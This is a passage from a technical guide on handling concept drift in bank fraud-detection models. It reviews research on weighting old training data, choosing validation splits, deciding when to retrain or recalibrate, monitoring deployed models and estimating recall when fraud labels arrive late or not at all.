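A single half-life gives all payments of the same age the same weight, even though some patterns last much longer than others. Jain and Shenoy (2022), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, let the rate of decay depend on the case. They give the example of social media, where people always discuss some topics but quickly drop others. At a bank, the signs that someone is using a stolen card at a petrol station might stay the same for a decade, while a gift-card trick might last a month.

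Jain and Shenoy's method starts from 16 exponential decay curves, ranging from very slow to very fast. For each training case, a second neural network, the scorer, sets how to mix the curves, and the mixture gives the weight for a case of that kind and age. To train the scorer, they set aside a small amount of data from just after the training period. They train the main model on the weighted cases, measure its error on the later data, and adjust the scorer in the direction that would have lowered that error, so it learns to favour old cases that help to predict later ones. They alternate between updating the two networks until both stop changing much.

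The largest test used 39 million photographs from social media, and the task was to identify which of 712 regions of the world each was taken in. *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift* (Jain and Shenoy, 2024), an account for Google Research, describes training on the first five years of photographs and testing on the next five. Accuracy was up to a relative 15% higher than with other methods for making training robust, and it declined more slowly over the test years. On a separate set of pictures of everyday objects, the scorer gave more weight to modern-looking cameras and computers than to old-fashioned ones.

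The same account compares two simpler approaches. One model trained on all the photographs in random order, many times over. The other trained on them month by month, so later months partly overwrote what it had learned from earlier ones. At the end of training, the second model was much less accurate because it had lost too much of that earlier learning, but its accuracy then declined far more slowly. The weights are intended to combine the first model's higher accuracy with the second's slower decline, by keeping all the data available and controlling how much to discount the past.

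The improvement came with lower accuracy on the distant past. Jain and Shenoy describe this as a deliberate trade-off because those photographs were unlikely to recur. For fraud that does recur, the same trade-off could lower recall. The method also depends heavily on the short period that guides the scorer. If that period is an unusual June, the scorer will learn which old payments help to predict that June rather than a typical month. A bank with 15 frauds a month has far too few to train a second network on one month's results, so it would do better with a single half-life.

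### Making old records resemble new ones

Weights can also depend only on how closely old cases resemble recent ones, regardless of age. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) used this approach to handle a sudden change in American medical records. In October 2015, hospitals and doctors switched to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes, with about five times as many codes as before. Lee and colleagues translated the old codes into new ones, but the frequency of some diagnoses still roughly doubled after the switch. A model trained on data up to 2013 had been slowly losing accuracy, and it lost much more between October and December 2015.

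They had more than three years of records from before the switch and three months from after it. They weighted the earlier patients so that the diagnosis codes were about as common in the weighted earlier records as in the later ones. They also matched the two groups' averages on a compressed version of each patient's history, which reflects the order of visits as well as the codes. Then they trained the prediction model on the weighted earlier patients.

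For predicting heart failure about a year ahead, this gave an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.58 for a model trained only on the three months of new records, with everything from before the switch discarded. For strokes, the figures were 0.61 and 0.53.

Most of that gain probably came from having more patients rather than from the weights. When Lee and colleagues compared weighted with unweighted old records, the weights raised PR-AUC for predicting heart failure a year ahead by 0.002 to 0.018, depending on the type of model. The unweighted models scored between 0.57 and 0.59, against a chance level of 0.5 because the study matched each patient who developed heart failure with one who didn't. Weighting improved all six types of model, but a bank with a similar problem should first try the old data without weights.

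Matching the inputs corrects for covariate shift only. It can't correct for the rise in manipulated customers, because the old payments that look like theirs are mostly labelled genuine. Weighting also can't add cases that are missing from the old data. If only a few old cases resemble the new ones, those few get most of the weight and the effective size falls sharply, which the bank can check with the formula above. But calculating the weights requires no recent labels, which is useful for fraud detection because the bank could match its old payments to June's before it knew which of June's were fraudulent.

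### Combining several windows

A bank that can't decide between window lengths can train a model on each and combine them. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* tested single windows and found that short ones adapt sooner but long ones do better eventually. Its system uses ten models with windows of random length, mostly between 1,000 and 3,000 cases. Each model updates whenever it has received as many new cases as its window holds, so the ones with short windows react first after a change. The system flags a case as unusual if any model does. It also runs ten drift detectors, and if all ten raise an alarm, it discards every model and starts again with the newest data.

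The paper measures performance as the square root of the product of recall and the share of normal cases left unflagged. Ten models with different window lengths scored 0.79 and 0.80 on two datasets, while a single model scored 0.70 on both. This comparison doesn't show whether the different window lengths mattered, because ten models with the same window might also have beaten one.

The results on card payments show why models' recall should be compared at the same number of alerts. The full system caught 76% of frauds, against 57% for a model that was never updated. But it flagged 5.6% of genuine payments instead of 1.3%, as one would expect when any of ten models can raise an alert. For a bank with 99,500 genuine payments a month, that would mean about 5,600 false alarms instead of 1,300. On a measure similar to AUROC, the full system scored only 0.92, against 0.90 for the model without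 updates. The data covered only two days, and the researchers created the change artificially by multiplying every input by 0.1.

The paper acknowledges that discarding all the models after an alarm is a weakness when old conditions return often. A false alarm does similar harm because it replaces well-trained models with ones trained on very little data.

A bank with labelled frauds can use a simpler version that avoids both problems. It trains one model on the last 3 months of payments, one on the last 12 and one on the last 36, then averages their scores. When estimating a single fraud rate, this gives each of the newest three months 16 times the weight of each of the oldest 24, and each month in between four times that weight. The oldest data stay in use after an alarm, but the two longer windows have two-thirds of the weight in the average even if they are badly out of date.

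### Where to put the validation data

Builders of neural networks need validation data to decide when to stop training. They usually use the newest part of the training window, which keeps the most relevant cases out of training. With tree models and logistic regression, they can retrain on all the data afterwards, as in the backtest, but doing this with a neural network leaves no validation data for deciding when to stop.

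In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) measured how much this habit hurts performance on a collection of industrial datasets with dated rows. Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the validation and test data unchanged, improved performance by an average of 1.62% across three types of neural network. The gain was largest, at 2.19%, for a network that predicts by looking up similar training cases, presumably because it could look up more recent ones. In a separate comparison, they kept the training data fixed and changed only the time gap between the training and validation data. Performance improved by 0.59% when that gap was more like the one between training and deployment.

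Cai and Ye therefore recommend training the network on the newest data and validating it on the oldest, the reverse of the usual split. They reason that conditions a few months before the training period differ from it about as much as conditions a few months after. Across eleven types of model, this improved performance by an average of 2.18% over the usual split. Choosing validation cases at random from the whole window gave a similar average improvement of 2.17%, but it raised the standard deviation across runs by 154%, compared with 17% for the reversed split.

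Cai and Ye used the random split only to divide the data available before deployment, and they still measured performance on later data. Its success is therefore consistent with the earlier warning about random splits.

Validating on the oldest data works only if conditions change fairly steadily and the cases are spread evenly over time. Cai and Ye found that the results depended strongly on the dataset, partly because some datasets had uneven sampling. The method doesn't work at all after a sudden break, because the months before the training window contain no information about what followed. The bank also shouldn't use the oldest months to set its decision threshold, because they reflect an old fraud rate.

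Cai and Ye also gave networks the date to help them distinguish old conditions from new ones. Entering it as a plain number, or as separate values for year, month, day and time, slightly lowered average performance across the three networks they tested. Converting it into waves that repeat every day, week, month and year, with an optional steady trend, raised the average by 0.54%. The individual networks gained 1.31%, 0.30% and 0.01%. These inputs suit seasonal patterns, but they can't help with a type of fraud that returns at irregular intervals.

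## When to retrain and what to monitor in deployment

A bank can choose how far back its training data go separately from how often it replaces its model. It can train on three years of payments and replace the model every month, or train on three months and keep the model for a year. Both choices affect how outdated the model is, so a bank may shorten the training period when the actual problem is that it has kept the model too long.

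### How label delay and the retraining interval add up

Suppose that labels take two months to arrive, instead of one as in earlier examples, and that the bank retrains every month.

| Date | Event | Age of the newest training case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | Customers make the last payments the July model can learn from | 0 |
| 1 July | April's labels are complete and the July model goes into use | 2 months |
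| 31 July | The July model scores its last payments | 3 months |
| 1 August | The next model, trained on data up to May, goes into use | 2 months |

If labels take two months to arrive and the bank retrains monthly, the newest training case is two to three months old. With quarterly retraining it is two to five months old, and with yearly retraining it is two to fourteen months old. The average age of the newest case is the label delay plus half the retraining interval. Retraining daily instead of monthly would lower that average from 2.5 months to about 2, whereas getting labels a month sooner would lower it to 1.5. Any time the bank spends training and approving a model adds to the average.

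Shortening the training window does little to offset infrequent retraining. When the fraud rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, as in the earlier example, a four-month window and a two-month delay leave the training data on average 4.5 months behind in the model's first month of use, so the estimate is 0.9 points too low. If the bank keeps the model for a year, the estimate is 3.1 points too low in the twelfth month. A one-month window would reduce that error only to 2.8 points.

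### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

A bank can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for a sign that something has changed. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, using synthetic data, network traffic and loans. The signs used were an error rate above a set level and an alarm from ADWIN. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in use while the new one was being prepared.

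When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, retraining on a schedule gave higher accuracy than retraining in response to signals, after both sudden and gradual changes. The difference was roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on synthetic data and up to 27 on network traffic. Signals worked better only when the data switched back and forth between two states. The error-rate rule used most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the change, while ADWIN missed gradual changes and left most of its retrainings unused when deployment was slow.

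Slow deployment can also disrupt a retraining schedule. If the bank plans 20 retrainings over 10,000 cases, one is due every 500 cases. If training and deploying a model takes as long as 520 cases take to arrive, each new model is still being prepared when the next retraining is due, so the bank gets only half the retrainings it planned.

When the model was also updated after every case, the choice of retraining rule made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Updating after every case requires immediate labels, which a bank doesn't have. Dasari's error-based signals also used immediate labels, so a bank's signals would come later and probably perform worse.

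Inputs can be monitored before labels arrive, but this also flags harmless changes. In a set of 590,000 online payments, Dasari found that 190 of 428 inputs differed significantly between the first and second halves, yet the model's performance did not consistently suffer. With that much data, even a tiny difference can be significant. If each half has 295,000 payments, a gap of about half a percentage point between an input's two cumulative distributions is enough for p < 0.001.

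Whether to act on a signal also depends on what retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, found that drift detectors work well when retraining is cheap but recommend it far too often when it is expensive. They also derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth paying for over T periods:

T − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that one period of newer training data can change the error rate. Suppose a bank scores 100,000 payments a month, one retraining costs as much as 10,000 errors, and L is 0.001. Then α is 0.1, and the limit for a year is 12 − 10 = 2 retrainings.

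The limit is loose, however. Retraining every month would prevent at most 100 errors in the first month, 200 in the second and so on, for a total of 7,800 over the year. Those errors would cost less than a single retraining, so the bank should not retrain at all that year.

### Recalibration and the credit-risk study

Recalibration keeps the model and changes only how its scores translate into probabilities. One common method, isotonic regression, uses recent outcomes to fit a curve that never falls as the score rises, so payments stay in the same order, apart from ties. Recalibration can therefore correct for a new base rate, but it can't make the model better at detecting a new type of fraud. It affects recall only if the bank uses a fixed probability threshold. Choosing new thresholds on recent data barely helped on the Bitcoin transactions.

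*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares recalibration with scheduled and selective retraining on 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. Rahman and Tabassum used an XGBoost model to predict default from ten facts about the loan and the borrower, and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

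The static policy trained a model once, on loans from before 2010. A second policy kept that model but recalibrated it every year on the previous year's outcomes. A third retrained the model every year on a three-year sliding window. The selective policy measured how far each year's inputs had moved from those of recent years. If the change was small, it did nothing. If the change was moderate, it recalibrated the model only if the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate. If the change was large, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if performance was poor.

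| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Volatility | Downside volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 45 |
| Selective | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 12 |

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. Downside volatility counts only the years in which performance got worse.

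The selective policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, yet it achieved about 60% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining. As expected, yearly recalibration improved the predicted probabilities but not the ranking.

Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the selective policy had the lowest volatility, but this is weak evidence for the policy. Volatility includes improvements as well as losses, so a model that is equally poor every year would have no volatility. Yearly retraining had lower downside volatility, which includes only losses. The 95% intervals for volatility also overlap heavily, at 0.026 to 0.069 for the selective policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The static model's measured volatility is just below its interval, which starts at 0.033. The intervals come from drawing single years at random, which breaks up their order and probably exaggerates year-to-year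 changes.

They also chose the policy's thresholds in hindsight. In the method they describe, the candidate drift thresholds come from the changes observed between 2010 and 2018, and the alarm levels for AUROC and calibration come from the static model's results in the same years. This contradicts a passage where they write that they set the thresholds with loans from before 2010. They tried 69 settings, which produced 23 distinct results, and picked the one with the lowest volatility within a cost limit. A lender in 2010 could not have tuned the policy this way, and yearly retraining was not tuned comparably.

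Rahman and Tabassum assume that a retraining costs 5 and a recalibration costs 1. One retraining and two recalibrations should then cost 7, not 12. The extra 5 may be the initial training, which they count as free for the static model. For a bank that has automated its retraining, the two actions might cost nearly the same, and the saving would be smaller. They also assume that each year's defaults are known by the end of that year, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

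### Retraining when malware changes

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off between accuracy and the number of retrainings. They sorted 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families by date and divided each family into batches of 50. In each batch, they trained a model on the first 30 apps and tested it on the other 20.

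They compared training once, retraining on every batch, and retraining only when a detector found a change in the inputs. Their own detector learns a region that contains most of the apps in one batch, then raises an alarm when the proportion outside that region changes by more than a set amount. The table gives the results for a small neural network.

| When the model retrains | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
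|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | All |
| Every batch | 0.967 | None |
| Alarm from their detector | 0.949 | About 65% |
| Alarm from a clustering method | 0.948 | About 58% |
| Alarm from a statistical test | 0.938 | About 69% |

The study's detector avoided about two-thirds of the retrainings, but the error rate rose by about half, from 3.3% to 5.1%. The study did not compare the detector with retraining on every third batch, which would take about as much computation. It is therefore unclear whether the detector's timing helped or whether any third of the retrainings would have done as well.

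Several features of the study's design make its accuracies higher than a real deployment would reach. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the models on the test apps because the batches were so small, and they describe this as a deliberate upper bound. They also chose the detectors' settings based on the results. The models that retrained on every batch were tested on apps from that same batch, so there was no label delay. The task was to tell one malware family from another, rather than malware from harmless apps, and the second family supplied the same 20 test apps every time, so half of each test set never changed.

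Taken together, these studies support a fixed schedule for a bank that can retrain cheaply and gets its labels late. Monitoring signals are more useful as a reason to investigate between scheduled retrainings.

### What to monitor

| Measure | When the bank knows it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | Same day | A broken input, more fraud, or a new mix of payments |
| Distribution of scores | Same day | The same causes, often before the number of alerts changes |
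| Disagreement between the old and new models | Once the new model is trained | Newer data have changed what the model learns |
| Base rate | After the label delay | The threshold may need to change |
| Recall | After the label delay | The model is missing more fraud |

The bank should read these measures together. If alerts double overnight, a broken input is more likely than a doubling of fraud. If recall falls while alerts and scores stay the same, the likely cause is a concept shift, such as the rise in manipulated customers.

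A sudden increase in disagreement can mean an unusual month has just entered or left the training window. Investigators can immediately check a sample of the payments that only one model flags.

Disagreement is a poor predictor of lost accuracy, though. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) trained decision trees on successive periods and measured how much the trees differed. For distinguishing two malware families, the best measure compared how heavily each tree relied on each input, and its average correlation with the next change in accuracy was 0.42. For distinguishing malware from harmless files, average correlations were only about 0.2. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. The share of identical predictions was never the measure most closely related to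 later accuracy.

Precision and F1 are risky triggers for retraining because they change with the base rate. In a simulation in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5% while the classifier stayed the same. F1 dropped by 0.49, but recall and the false positive rate changed by less than 0.01. A bank that tracks those two rates separately is less likely to mistake a month with few positive cases for a failing model.

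False alarms also add up when checks are frequent. The same paper tested an alarm threshold that chance alone should cross in about 0.3% of checks. When nothing changed, the monitor still raised at least one false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs, depending on how much past data it averaged. The bank can run the monitor on data from stable past periods and choose a threshold that would have given, say, one false alarm a year.

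### Frauds that never get a label

Investigators check flagged payments, so the bank finds nearly all the frauds among them. It learns of an unflagged fraud only if someone reports it, and some customers never notice a small theft. In the July example, the model flags 400 of 500 frauds. If customers report 60 of the 100 it missed, the bank knows of 460 frauds and calculates a recall of 400/460, or 87%, when the true recall is 80%.

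Early recall figures are too high because customers' reports of missed fraud arrive later than investigators' findings. If customers have reported only 20 of the missed frauds by the end of July, recall appears to be 95%. Measured recall then falls as more reports come in, even though the model has not changed. The bank should compare months only after giving each the same time for labels to arrive.

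Checking a random sample of unflagged payments corrects the remaining error. If the bank checks one in 100, each unreported fraud it finds counts as 100 in the estimate. In one month it would check 992 payments and find, on average, 0.4 of the 40 unreported frauds, so one month's estimate is nearly useless. Over a year it would find about five, and the estimate of average recall would have a standard error of about three percentage points.

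The bank can get a more precise estimate by checking a larger share of the high-scoring payments just below the threshold, where missed frauds are more common. It then weights each fraud it finds by the inverse of that payment's chance of selection. Suppose 30 of the 40 unreported frauds are among the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged payments. Checking one in four of those and one in 200 of the rest takes about the same number of checks and cuts the standard error by about a quarter.

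Missing labels can also make recall look too low. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* simulates this problem on real card payments by keeping the labels of all unflagged payments but of only a random 10% of flagged ones. Measured recall was about 0.43 too low on average over 15 runs. In the July example, the same rule would leave labels for 40 flagged frauds and all 100 missed ones, for an apparent recall of 29%.

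Counting each checked case ten times reduced the average error to 0.005 or less. This weighting works only if the bank knows how likely each payment was to be checked. In another simulation, positive cases were more likely to be checked than negative ones, and weights that didn't account for this made the recall estimate 0.23 too high.

The paper's own method fills in each missing label with the model's estimated probability, adjusted to match past outcomes, so it needs no such weights. On the card payments, it underestimated recall by only 0.01 when labels arrived immediately, but by about 0.14 when they arrived late. A bank's labels arrive late, so random checks with known probabilities are safer for it.

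### A check before release

Before replacing the current model, the bank should confirm that the new one catches more fraud on recent data and does not fail on older data.

The model for 1 August trains on data up to May, while the current model's data ends in April, so setting May aside for the recent test would remove the only new month from training. Instead, the bank can divide its customers into five groups, train on four and score the May payments of the fifth, then repeat this for each group. Every May payment then gets a score from a model that did not train on that customer.

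Suppose the current model and the new model each raise 800 alerts for May, which had 500 frauds. The new model catches 45 frauds that the current one misses, and misses 25 that the current one catches. Its recall is four percentage points higher, with a standard error of √70/500, or about 1.7 points.

This test slightly favours the new model, which has trained on other frauds from May. In August it will score payments made two to three months after its newest training case, and no labelled payments yet exist that long after it. The bank should therefore release the new model only if it has a clear lead, such as two standard errors. Otherwise, waiting does little harm, because the bank can test again a month later, when the advantage of newer data will usually be larger. After a release, the bank can keep the old model scoring payments in the background and compare the two again when August's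 labels arrive.

For the older periods, the bank stores labelled payments from times that were difficult in different ways, such as a December, the month of the gift-card fraud and the last appearance of each rare type of fraud. It must keep these payments out of all training. It can also blank out an important input in recent payments to check whether the model depends on it as heavily as the lung-cancer models depended on their codes.

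The new model can do somewhat worse than the current one on the stored periods. A reasonable rule is that, at an equal number of alerts, its recall may be at most ten percentage points lower in any period with at least 100 frauds. Suppose the gift-card month has just left a three-month training window, and recall on the stored payments from that month drops from 80% with the current model to 50% with the new one. The bank should then keep the current model and train another with a longer window, unless it has good reason to believe that the fraud can't return.
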